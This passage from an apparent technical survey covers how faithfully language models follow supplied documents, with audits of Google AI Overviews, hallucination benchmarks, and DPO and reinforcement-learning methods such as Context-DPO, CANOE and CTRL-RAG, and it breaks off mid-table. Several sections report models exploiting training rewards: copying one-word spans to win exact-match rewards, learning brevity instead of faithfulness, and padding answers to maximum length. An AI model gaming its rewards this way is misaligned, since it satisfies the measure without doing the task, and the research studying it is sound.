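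Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score but came fourth on Grounding, the only test that measures faithfulness to a supplied document. The margins of error are about 2 points, so it is level with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro is clearly ahead. Parametric measures whether a model answers correctly from memory. Search compares a short final answer with the correct one, so a model can get credit even if the pages it found don't support its answer.

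Faithfulness doesn't seem to improve automatically with other abilities. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the score rose by 13 points on Parametric and 20 on Search but fell by 5 on Grounding. Gemini 2.5 Flash recalls less than half as much as Gemini 3 Pro on Parametric, but it is just as faithful to a document. OpenAI's o3 is good at finding answers with a search engine but very poor at keeping to a text.

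The four best Grounding scores belong to Gemini models and GPT-5. Judges' bias towards their own model families could have added a point or two to these scores, but it can't be the main reason they are high, because o3 and GPT-5.1 come from the same company as one of the judges and scored poorly.

In a March 2026 newsletter, Mikhail Doroshenko reported that GPT-5.2 led Kaggle's Grounding leaderboard with 76.17%, about two points above December's best score and 26 above GPT-5.1's. Developers have since released considerably stronger models, but their Grounding scores are hard to find, so these numbers are a dated guide to the best systems of late 2026. The benchmark also leaves out documents that are false or lack the answer, but FaithEval and similar tests cover them.

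### Google's AI Overviews

Outside benchmarks, a model often has to work from several messy documents. Google's AI Overviews, which reach more than two billion people, are summaries that a version of its Gemini model writes above the search results, with links to the pages they draw on. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and received 7,583 Overviews. They saved the cited pages and used Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning to split the Overviews into claims and compare each of 98,020 claims with the full text of all the pages its Overview cited.

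The pages supported 89.0% of the claims. The other 11.0%, or about one in nine, divide as follows:

- For 7.0% of all claims, no cited page mentioned the point. One Overview named AXS as a ticket seller for the Coachella festival, and the cited pages named only other sellers.
- For 2.7%, a cited page contradicted the claim. One Overview had the Artemis II mission orbiting the Moon, while the source explained that it would loop around without entering orbit.
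- For 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other.

Checker error probably doesn't explain much of the unsupported share. Two annotators reviewed 100 of Grok's verdicts and upheld 98, including every verdict of "unsupported" in the sample. Missing pages are a bigger problem. Xu and colleagues didn't collect posts from social media and video sites, which made up 14% of the references. If those posts supported every omitted or contradicted claim in the Overviews that cite them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Overviews about the weather also caused false alarms, because they take figures from Google's live data and the forecasts on the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them. The true rate is therefore probably somewhat below one in nine.

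In the same data, only 41.9% of the Overviews had support for every claim. Under the all-or-nothing rule of FACTS Grounding, the system would therefore score 42, even though 89% of its claims were supported.

A second audit, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), found much weaker support. The researchers sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and checked the resulting Overviews with HallOumi, a small open classifier. HallOumi classified 47.1% of the statements that had a citation and could be checked as supported. Correcting for the classifier's errors raised the estimate to 56.7%, with an interval of 45.3% to 68.6%. A fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation. One Overview told the parent of a child with a bumped head to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited gave that advice.

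This is hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' results, in which health was the best category, with 94.8% support. Agnoli and colleagues point to their harder questions, which averaged 44 words, and their different checker, HallOumi, as explanations. Neither seems sufficient to explain the difference. Support fell only from 52% on their simplest questions to 46% on the most complex. HallOumi is certainly too strict, but when people checked 100 of the same statements by hand, they too found support for only 67%.

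The two studies defined support differently, which may explain part of the remaining gap between their results. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited anywhere in the Overview backed it, while Agnoli and colleagues looked at the pages attached to the particular statement. If an Overview attaches the wrong link to a claim but cites the right page elsewhere, the claim passes only Xu and colleagues' test. Agnoli and colleagues' test is more relevant to a reader who wants to check one sentence.

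Agnoli and colleagues also graded the Overviews against criteria written by physicians and found no relationship between how well the citations supported an Overview and how accurate and complete it was (a rank correlation of 0.01). Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them (40.4% of the available points compared with 39.2%). Gemini may be answering largely from memory, or it may write the answer first and then look for matching pages. The pages themselves may also be unreliable.

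Outside auditors can't tell where an unsupported claim came from, because they see only the finished text and its links. The claim could have come from the model's memory, from a page the model read but didn't cite, or from a live data feed. Separating the model's effect from that of retrieval would require running the same model with and without search.

### The same model with and without search

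In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) did this for two models, though not for Gemini. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. A judge then looks up each cited work, opening the full text where it can, and checks whether the reference is real and correct and whether its content supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

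Web search cut the hallucination rate, averaged over the four subjects, from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode. The programming questions make these averages harder to interpret, because the answers rarely have citations and the judge instead checks whether the software packages and functions exist. Without those questions, the rate falls from about 71% to 31% for Claude and from about 61% to 46% for GPT-5.2. The questions are difficult and concern obscure details, so the rates shouldn't be read as typical of everyday use.

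The rates without search measure something other than faithfulness to a supplied source. The model has no document and has to recall both a fact and where it came from. With search, it can read before it writes. For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately:

| Model | Wrong reference | Content not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
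| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

With search, both models now cite real papers more than nine times in ten. The remaining errors are mostly subtler ones, in which a model cites a real paper for something it doesn't contain. In one case, a model cited the paper on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as a source of "time-sensitive knowledge", although SimpleQA only includes questions whose answers don't change over time.

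Retrieval also contributes to the remaining failures. Many research papers exist mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the search results, so a model might have only a paper's title and abstract and guess the details. Fan and colleagues also found that GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, while Claude cited more encyclopedia-style pages, which are easier to read in full. Some of the gap between 51.6% and 29.5% may therefore reflect which pages the models could open rather than a difference in faithfulness. A model that writes details it couldn't read is still making an error, since it could have left them out, but better access to the text would prevent many of these errors without any change to the model.

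Search helped least with law. GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it, while Claude's fell from 44.8% to 33.0%. Most of these questions come from an earlier study, *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), in which Varun Magesh and colleagues assessed the leading AI tools for legal research. Xu and colleagues cite that study as evidence that retrieval does not eliminate hallucinations or citation errors.

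In long conversations, models can repeat their own earlier mistakes, and better search alone won't prevent this. In the legal, research and medical questions, hallucinations became more common in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared in its later ones. By then the mistake is part of the prompt, alongside the search results, and the model can treat it as another source.

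## Training on pairs of faithful and unfaithful answers

A model that misreports a document in its prompt can often report it correctly too, but is less likely to. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes advantage of this by making a chosen answer more probable relative to a rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method for human preferences, but a checker can choose between the answers instead, or a developer can write one faithful answer and one unfaithful one.

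### The DPO loss

Take a prompt x with a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l (w and l stand for "winner" and "loser"). The loss for this pair is

loss = −log σ(m)

m = β × [log(π(y_w | x) ÷ π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) ÷ π_ref(y_l | x))]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to answer y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The first logarithm measures how much training has raised the probability of the chosen answer, and the second does the same for the rejected one. Their difference, multiplied by β, is the margin m. As the margin grows, σ(m) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m)) rises from 0 toward 1, so the loss approaches zero. Training minimizes the average loss over all pairs.

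The loss follows from the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains. Solving that formula for the reward gives β × log(π ÷ π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO then uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another is σ of the difference between their rewards. The prompt's term is the same for both answers, so it cancels, leaving the loss above. In that loss, the comparison with the frozen copy replaces a separate KL penalty.

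Suppose the leaflet in the prompt gives 1931, and the starting model answers "The museum opened in 1931" three times in ten and "The museum opened in 1934" the other seven. The leaflet's year is the chosen answer. Before the first update the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the margin is 0. The update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a strength proportional to σ(−m), which starts at 0.5. The words "The museum opened in" are the same in both answers, so their contributions cancel and the whole update falls on the year. With β at 0.5, training on this pair would go like this:

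| Probability of "1931" | Probability of "1934" | Margin | Loss | σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.72 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The pair produces smaller updates as the model learns it. With β at 0.1, σ(−m) would still be 0.37 in the last row, so the model could move further from its starting point before the updates became small.

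The loss depends only on the margin, so it also falls when both answers become less probable, provided the probability of "1934" drops faster. The lost probability then goes to some third answer that nobody has checked.

### Where the rejected answer comes from

Most faithfulness methods use this loss and differ in how they get the rejected answer. A useful rejected answer contains a mistake the model might make, and it differs from the chosen answer more in faithfulness than in style.

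Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, got such answers by making the documents false. They took facts about popular subjects from Wikidata, a public database, so that models would probably know them. GPT-4 wrote passages containing the facts, and software then replaced names with others of the same type. In one example, the passages make the English footballer Bobby Moore an American and give the United States a president called Željko Komšić. The model must name the head of state of Moore's country. In the chosen answer, reasoning from the altered passages leads to Komšić. The rejected answer, which Bi and colleagues call "stubborn", concludes with Charles III.

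The resulting dataset, ConFiQA, has 18,000 questions in three equal parts. Some need a single fact, which the passage gets wrong. The others need a chain of two to four facts, with either one link or every link false. Bi and colleagues measured how often a model's answer followed the passage, before and after training:

| Model | One fact | Chain, one link false | Chain, all links false |
|---|---|---|---|
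| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% → 92.3% | 45.4% → 54.3% | 38.8% → 52.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% → 69.7% | 30.6% → 54.6% | 21.7% → 48.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3% → 78.6% | 21.7% → 48.7% | 14.1% → 46.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% → 74.3% | 21.7% → 61.2% | 10.0% → 54.9% |

These are large gains, though the advertised 280% improvement for Qwen2 is an average of three relative gains, inflated by the one that started from 10.0%. The gains carried over to Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, here with similarly altered documents. The trained models followed the document about 94% of the time on average. Training did little harm to answers from memory. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions without a document, the main score changed most for Mistral, falling 2 points.

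Prompting alone can produce some of the gain. Presenting the passage as someone's opinion and instructing the model to follow it raised Qwen2's score on single facts from 24.0% to 58.0%, but slightly lowered Llama 3's.

It is less clear whether the rejected answers are essential. When Bi and colleagues used SFT on the chosen answers alone, Llama 3 rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%. *SFAD* (Chen, Wang and Hu, 2026) also reports that a model still relied heavily on its memory after SFT, while DPO changed its behaviour. But *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that SFT raised Llama 3 8B from 49.2% to 65.1% on ConFiQA by exact match, close to the 66.3% reached with Context-DPO. The near-zero effect of SFT in Bi and colleagues' study is probably due more to that particular run than to SFT itself.

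Swapping names is easy to automate. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) contains 99,094 training questions made this way from two existing collections. The pairs in *SFAD* have more varied errors. Software splits a good answer into claims and alters some of them by swapping in another name from the same document, changing a number slightly, or negating a relation. It then rewrites the result as fluent text. A rejected answer about the museum might give the year of its renovation as its opening year, which is a more plausible mistake than a random date.

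### Errors written on purpose

*TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) builds pairs of summaries, with a good summary as the chosen answer and an altered copy as the rejected one. To make the copy, a language model replaces names, dates and similar details with false ones, then paraphrases one or more sentences and adds information that the source lacks. Lakara and colleagues trained the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on these pairs and used GPT-4o to score the share of faithful statements in its summaries. The model scored 0.72 before training. It scored 0.71 after training with false details alone, 0.77 with false details and light rewriting, and 0.71 with false details and heavy rewriting. The researchers' explanation is that when the two summaries differ too much, the model learns the style of the chosen one instead of its faithfulness.

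They also tried using three rejected summaries for each chosen one, in several versions of the loss, and none did better than a single rejected summary. The benefit of DPO shrank as the models grew:

| Qwen2.5 size | Untrained | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

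A model that already scores 0.95 has little room to improve on this test, so the table doesn't rule out a benefit for larger models on harder documents. Artificial errors may also be too easy for a model that no longer makes them.

### Errors from a disabled model

In *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) get more natural errors by switching off parts of the model while it writes. Their method, RHIO, targets attention heads, the small components that determine which earlier tokens influence the next one. Some of these, called retrieval heads, mostly copy material from the prompt. Switching off 100 retrieval heads in Llama 2 7B lowered its faithfulness score from 80.1 to 35.6, while switching off other heads at random made no significant difference.

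With the heads disabled, the model still writes fluently and in its own style. Its errors also resemble those of the intact model. Fabrications made up 36% of them, compared with 40% normally, and about half in both cases came from incomplete use of the documents. Huang and colleagues compared four sources of unfaithful answers for training the 7B model, which averaged 73.0 after SFT on faithful answers alone. The average rose to 73.4 with swapped names, 73.5 with altered relations, 76.4 with answers that a model was asked to make unfaithful, and 80.0 with answers from the model with disabled heads. The small gains from swapped names and altered relations agree with the *TrueBrief* result that false details alone taught the model nothing useful.

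That comparison didn't use DPO. RHIO's main recipe puts a "faithful" or "unfaithful" marker before each answer, trains the model to write both kinds, and prompts it for the faithful kind when someone uses it. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues ran DPO on pairs with the same kind of rejected answers. The average rose from about 73 to 77 for the 7B model and from 74 to 80 for the 13B model, so the pairs help with DPO too.

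### Repeating the process on the model's own answers

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *REFO*, avoid both invented documents and invented errors. Their training uses real search questions with relevant passages, 1,000 of them per round for five rounds. Each round has two stages:

1. The model answers each question with and without the passage. The answer written with it is chosen, and the answer written from memory is rejected.
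2. The newly trained model and its previous version both answer with the passage. The newer answer is chosen and the older one is rejected. This stage runs up to twice and stops early if the model no longer improves.

Newer answers aren't always better, and an answer from memory may happen to agree with the passage. A small checker therefore scores both answers, and the software keeps a pair only if the chosen answer scores higher by a set margin. In the first stage, this margin rises from 0.2 to 0.4 over the rounds. Training starts with the pairs whose scores differ most.

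Wang and colleagues compared REFO with Context-DPO on ConFiQA and on NQ-Swap, another set of search questions with altered documents. An answer counts as correct if it contains the expected words.

| Model and test | Before | Context-DPO | REFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, NQ-Swap | 73.5% | 82.8% | 90.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, ConFiQA with all links false | 33.7% | 71.7% | 74.0% |
| Mistral 7B, NQ-Swap | 67.8% | 79.6% | 87.8% |
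| Mistral 7B, ConFiQA with all links false | 27.8% | 51.5% | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, NQ-Swap | 79.4% | 82.1% | 84.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ConFiQA with all links false | 40.2% | 47.0% | 43.2% |

Context-DPO has an advantage on ConFiQA because it trains on that kind of question, so REFO's results there for Llama and Mistral are impressive. With Qwen2.5, Context-DPO still does better on both kinds of chain. The comparison also favours REFO somewhat, because its starting model had already had some fine-tuning for faithfulness. Still, when Wang and colleagues left out the second stage, Llama and Mistral levelled off at lower scores, which suggests that repeated comparison with an earlier version of the model helps.

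A variant of REFO gives each pair its own β, based on how much the model attends to the passage while writing the chosen answer. The variant learned faster in the early rounds, but its final scores were sometimes better and sometimes worse than plain REFO's.

### Pairs for a model that answers from memory

DPO was first used to improve factual accuracy in closed-book training. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had a model write ten short biographies of each person in a list and used FActScore to score them against Wikipedia. They compared all the biographies of the same person in pairs, up to 45 per person, and chose the higher-scoring one in each pair. After DPO on these pairs, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an error rate 58% lower than that of Llama-2-chat, Meta's version trained on human preferences. For medical questions, the reduction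 was 40%.

Tian and colleagues also tried a score that needs no documents. They turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it 20 times, and used the share of answers that matched the most common one as a measure of confidence. Using this score also reduced errors, but only the version with Wikipedia both cut the number of wrong statements and raised the number of correct ones.

Training a model to prefer answers written with a search engine can make it less accurate, even when those answers are more accurate than its own. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama 2 7B, which had a FActScore of 39.1 when writing biographies from memory and 55.4 when it could look things up. DPO on pairs ranked from its own unaided answers raised the score to 41.6. DPO with the looked-up biographies as chosen answers and the unaided ones as rejected lowered it to 23.5, with about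 35 wrong facts per biography instead of 22.

Lin and colleagues think the looked-up biographies contained facts that the model hadn't learned. A few hundred examples can't teach a model thousands of obscure facts, but they can teach it that good biographies are full of such facts, and it then makes them up. REFO's first stage uses almost the same pairs and has the opposite effect, because it trains a model that will have the document when it answers. Preferring "1931" teaches the model to take the year from the leaflet if the leaflet is in the prompt, but may teach it to state a year confidently for every museum if it isn't.

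FLAME therefore trains the model on its own answers to factual questions, and uses human-written answers for requests such as stories. It also adds pairs ranked by factual accuracy to ordinary preference pairs. With Llama 2 70B, it scored 5.6 points higher on FActScore than standard training, and its answers were about as helpful, winning 51.2% of comparisons against those from standard training. A later paper, *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026), adds true-or-false labels to existing preference pairs to correct pairs in which people preferred the less factual answer.

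A single preference between whole biographies is an imprecise training signal, because the preferred biography usually contains errors too. *FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) instead labels individual sentences. DPO can't easily use these labels because two biographies rarely have matching sentences to compare. *FACTALIGN* therefore uses a related method, Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which needs only a label of good or bad for each item. A sentence is good if Wikipedia supports every claim in it. A second label, for the whole answer, depends on the answer's F1 score, which takes into account recall as well as precision.

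### Old pairs and short answers

A fixed set of pairs reflects the errors the model made before training. Once the model stops answering "1934", a pair that rejects "1934" has little further effect, even if the model has started making a new error, such as calling the customs house a mill. Huang and Chen addressed this by collecting and labelling new answers in each of three rounds.

Pairs from a different model have a similar weakness. *CroCo* (2026), a study of training across languages, found that pairs written by another model improved EuroLLM-9B by at most 1.7 points and often not at all. Pairs made from EuroLLM-9B's own answers helped in 10 of 14 settings. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) found that models that answer questions about images still often made their most common errors after training on outside pairs.

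*P²-DPO* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the loss itself. If the starting model gives a chosen answer a probability of one in a million, training might raise it to one in a thousand. With β at 0.5 and the rejected answer's probability unchanged, this 1,000-fold increase lowers σ(−m) from 0.5 to 0.03. The updates then nearly stop, although the model still gives the chosen answer only about one time in a thousand.

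Fresh pairs aren't always better, though. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025), Llama 3 learned more from its own answers, but the smaller Phi-2 learned more from outside ones. A third model, Zephyr, did best when trained on outside answers first, then its own. A weak model may not write enough good answers to choose from.

DPO can also learn to prefer shorter answers instead of more faithful ones, because removing unsupported claims tends to make the chosen answers shorter than the rejected ones. In one dataset studied in *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), the rejected answer was longer in at least 98% of pairs, by an average factor of 2.2 to 3.5. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, who compare reinforcement learning with a DPO baseline, sample ten answers per question and score them with VeriScore. They then choose the pair with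 the largest difference in precision among those whose lengths are within about 10% of each other. They warn that without such a length rule, the model learns to write much shorter answers.

The same effect distorts evaluations. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) asked a system 50 questions with instructions to answer briefly, normally or in detail, and found that length had a large effect on measured faithfulness. Some of the apparent advantage of its concise configurations came from brevity alone. Lakara and colleagues saw the same pattern in summaries and ranked their models by the average of faithfulness and completeness.

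Gains on short answers may also fail to carry over to long ones. Si and colleagues found that training Llama 3 8B with Context-DPO raised its exact-match score on ConFiQA by 17 points, but raised its faithfulness by only about one point in news summaries, simplified Wikipedia sentences and paragraph-length answers. Its accuracy fell from 52.0% to 37.5% on multiple-choice questions from FaithEval, whose documents, like ConFiQA's, contradict common knowledge. The two answers in a Context-DPO pair usually differ mainly in one or a few names. Training on such pairs therefore gives the model very little practice at combining passages, which a long answer can do badly even when every name is right.

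## Reinforcement learning with the documents in the prompt

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, at any length, and the developer needs only a way to score them, not pairs of answers. The easiest score to compute is whether the final answer is right. If a question has a known answer, software can compare the model's answer with it and award 1 for a match or 0 otherwise, without a checker.

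But this score doesn't depend on where the answer came from. Suppose the leaflet in the prompt correctly gives 1931 as the year the museum opened, and the model also remembers that year. The model earns 1 whether it reads the answer from the leaflet or recalls it, so GRPO doesn't favour reading. If the documents are long and the model's memory is good, recall may even be right more often than reading, and training will then favour recall.

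In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) measured how much a 7-billion-parameter model depends on the medical literature it retrieves before answering exam questions. After SFT, they trained one version with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers, which raised its accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%. They then replaced the documents it had retrieved with documents about unrelated questions. Its accuracy fell by 5 points, compared with 8 for the SFT model, so the GRPO training had made the model less dependent on what it read.

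A reward for correct answers can teach a model to rely on the document if memory isn't much help with the questions. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used such a reward to train Qwen3-4B on 1,600 reading-comprehension questions. On the FaithEval questions whose documents contradict common knowledge, its accuracy rose from 28.2% to 61.8%. Some of this rise probably came from learning the answer format, because they started with a base model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. Still, the trained model followed false documents far more often, although the reward didn't target this behavior.

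### Questions that memory gets wrong

One solution, then, is to keep the simple reward and choose the questions carefully. Si and colleagues built 10,000 questions for a method called CANOE. They started with facts about popular subjects from Wikidata, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Super Mario, country of origin, Japan". GPT-4o wrote a question about each fact and a passage containing it, and the object became the known answer. There are four kinds of question:

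| Kind | Number | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 2,000 | Contains the answer directly |
| Reasoning | 2,000 | Contains a chain of two to four facts that leads to the answer |
| Inconsistent | 1,000 | Mixes passages from up to three questions in random order |
| Counterfactual | 5,000 | Follows one of the other three patterns, but with a false answer in place of the true one |

A model can't do well on the counterfactual questions by answering from memory. If the passage gives Super Mario's country of origin as South Korea, the answer "Japan" gets no reward. A model that knew every fact in Wikidata but never read a passage could get at most half of the 10,000 questions right.

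For each question, the model writes out its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short answer of a few words. Si and colleagues call the training method Dual-GRPO because it rewards both answers. The total reward has three parts, each worth 0 or 1:

R = R_accuracy + R_proxy + R_format

R_accuracy is 1 if the short answer exactly matches the known one, and R_format is 1 if the output has the required layout. R_proxy tests the long answer indirectly. Software replaces the passage with the long answer and has the model answer the question again. R_proxy is 1 if the model gives the right short answer. For example, "The museum opened in 1931, according to its leaflet" would pass this test, while "The leaflet describes the museum's history" would usually fail.

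R_proxy checks only that the long answer contains the key fact. "The museum opened in 1931 and has a café" passes even if the leaflet doesn't mention a café. A long answer that copies the entire passage would pass too. Si and colleagues tried adding a reward based on length to prevent this, but it made no significant difference.

The long answer was essential. When Si and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the same questions with ordinary GRPO and a reward for accuracy, the model learned to copy a short span of text from the passage, whatever the task. Asked for the type and definition of a dance, it wrote "Ballet". Its summary of an article about a struggling comedy club was "Comedy clubs". The reward required an exact match with the few words of the known answer, so a complete and faithful sentence earned 0. GPT-4o's rating of the model's long answers fell from 64.3 to 23.5 with this reward,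 but rose to 79.7 with Dual-GRPO.

The table compares Llama 3 8B before training, after SFT on the same 10,000 questions, and after CANOE. For the first three tests, the score is the share of responses that contain or select the right answer. For the last three, it is the share in which MiniCheck found support for every statement.

| Test | Untrained | SFT | CANOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA (altered facts) | 58.2 | 70.3 | 80.9 |
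| FaithEval (documents that contradict common knowledge) | 52.0 | 43.0 | 74.6 |
| Questions with real retrieved passages | 44.8 | 21.0 | 51.7 |
| News summaries | 64.2 | 62.2 | 74.4 |
| Simplified Wikipedia sentences | 77.1 | 74.2 | 84.4 |
| Paragraph-length answers | 58.5 | 55.3 | 64.9 |

CANOE improved every score, including those for long answers, which Context-DPO had barely changed. SFT on the same questions improved results on ConFiQA but worsened them on the other five tests, so CANOE's gains came from the reward as well as the data.

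Across all eleven test sets, the average rose from 57.4 to 73.6, above GPT-4o's 65.3. Si and colleagues also report a larger increase, from 47.7 to 70.3, when most of the short tasks are scored by exact match. That figure partly reflects whether a model has learned to answer in very few words. The lead over GPT-4o comes mainly from tests with false documents, which resemble half of CANOE's training data. GPT-4o did better on the real retrieved passages and on all three long-answer tests.

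False documents may matter less than one would expect from the design. When Si and colleagues replaced the counterfactual questions with the same number of ordinary ones, the average score on short tasks fell from 73.1 to 67.8. The untrained model had scored 51.9, so about three quarters of the gain remained without any false documents.

### Rewarding dependence on a document

CTRL-RAG, by Tan and colleagues, rewards answers that the model would have been much less likely to write without one of the documents. This method works with true documents, but someone has to label in advance which documents support the answer and which are irrelevant.

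Let y be an answer of T tokens, q the question and D the full set of documents. The answer's log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities:

S(y | D) = Σ log P(y_t | q, D, earlier tokens)

Software then removes one supporting document at a time and recalculates the log-likelihood of the same answer. The most critical document is the one whose removal lowers the value most. If d* is that document, the evidential contribution is

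E(y) = S(y | D) − S(y | D without d*)

and the reward is

R(y) = E(y) ÷ √T if E(y) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Tan and colleagues set the threshold τ to 1. In their preliminary analysis, more than 95% of answers scoring below 1 contained no recognisable information from the supporting documents.

For example, suppose the leaflet mentions only that the museum opened in the same year as the railway station, and a history of the station gives that year as 1931. A visitor asks when the museum opened, and one sampled answer is "The museum opened in 1931, the same year as the railway station", which has 16 tokens. If its log-likelihood is −4 with both documents, −14 without the leaflet and −20 without the station's history, then the station's history is the critical document and E is −4 − (−20) = 16. The answer is nearly nine million (e^16) times as probable with that document as without it. Dividing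 E by the square root of the number of tokens gives a reward of 16/√16 = 4.

A faithful answer can still be wrong or useless, so CTRL-RAG combines this reward with one for correctness. It first rescales the rewards within each group so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then multiplies each by 1 if the response contains the known answer and by 0 if it doesn't. With invented figures for three more answers, the group might look like this:

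| Answer | T | E | E ÷ √T after threshold | Rescaled | Contains "1931"? | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The museum opened in 1931, the same year as the railway station." | 16 | 16 | 4 | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| "In 1931." | 4 | 6 | 3 | 0.75 | Yes | 0.75 |
| "The museum opened in the same year as the railway station, which dates from some point in the early 1930s." | 25 | 10 | 2 | 0.5 | No | 0 |
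| "The museum opened in 1934." | 9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | No | 0 |

The third answer depends on the documents but never gives the year, so multiplying by correctness removes its reward. However, the correctness test is crude and would pass "In 1931 or 1934" because it contains the right string.

Dividing E by √T is a compromise between leaving it uncorrected and dividing it by T. E is a sum over tokens, so it tends to grow with length. Without a correction, the model soon wrote repetitive answers that ran to the maximum length. Dividing by T kept answer length from changing and slowed learning. With √T, answers grew at first and then settled at a stable length. Long answers still have an advantage. If two answers gain equally per token from the documents and one is four times as long, the longer one gets twice the reward.

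This reward depends on the words of the answer, not on how the model produced them. If the model learned in earlier training that the museum opened in 1931, the year is probable with or without the documents, so E is small even if the model took the year from them. The reward therefore mostly trains the model on facts that are improbable without the documents. It is also higher for distinctive wording from the documents, which could encourage copying.

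Tan and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen3, with and without written reasoning before the answer. The scores below come from PRGB, a benchmark that puts placeholders in the documents so that memory can't supply the answers:

| Training | 8B, reasoning | 8B, no reasoning | 30B, reasoning | 30B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 84.7 | 74.1 | 84.5 | 73.8 |
| SFT, then correctness reward | 86.7 | 76.6 | 85.9 | 76.7 |
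| SFT, then evidence reward | 88.1 | 76.6 | 89.5 | 78.7 |
| SFT, then both multiplied | 89.4 | 77.6 | 88.9 | 79.3 |

Models trained with the combined reward scored a modest 1.0 to 3.0 points higher than those trained with the correctness reward alone, which had already improved every model. For the 30B model without reasoning, adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them raised the PRGB score slightly, to 80.0, but lowered the average on ordinary questions from 83.7 to 82.7, probably because addition gives some credit to wrong answers that use the documents.

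In another test, Tan and colleagues had a trained model answer questions with and without the documents. It got 83.8% right with them and 27.9% without. Qwen's instruction-tuned 30B model got 72.0% right with them and 29.1% without. During training, accuracy without documents hardly changed while the benefit from having them grew by about 6 points, so the model had learned to use the documents better without forgetting much of what it already knew.

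The method needs extra computation because each answer has to go through the model again for every supporting document that the software removes. Tan and colleagues also had to drop the KL penalty. With the penalty's weight, β, between 0.01 and 0.05, rewards fell within 20 steps and the model produced garbled or repetitive text. Their explanation is that rewarding the model for making answers more probable conflicts with penalizing it for changing probabilities. CANOE trained successfully with β at 0.04, so the problem seems specific to this reward. A much lighter penalty might still work, since Tan and colleagues report no tests with β between 0 and 0.01.

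### Checking each step of the reasoning

A model can also make a mistake while using the documents and still reach the right answer. For example, it might misread the station's date as 1913 in its reasoning but answer "1931". A reward for the final answer reinforces the whole text, including the misreading.

Pham, Le and Luu (2026) built *GRACE*, a benchmark for finding such mistakes. It is unrelated to a method for training abstention that is also called GRACE. They had ten models reason step by step from supplied passages, and people labelled 2,044 steps in 437 of the resulting chains. A step counts as faithful if the passages support every claim in it or the claims follow logically from the passages. Among the chains with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still ended in the correct answer. Pham and colleagues selected chains on which automatic judges disagreed, which made the set unusually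 hard to judge, so the share could be different in ordinary use.

They then trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GRPO. One version of each received a reward for the words its final answer shared with the known answer. The other also received a reward from a small checker that labelled every reasoning step as faithful or unfaithful. Each cell shows the score before training, with the answer reward alone, and with both rewards:

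| Qwen3 size | Questions across several passages | Logic questions | Faithfulness, Qwen judge | Faithfulness, Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
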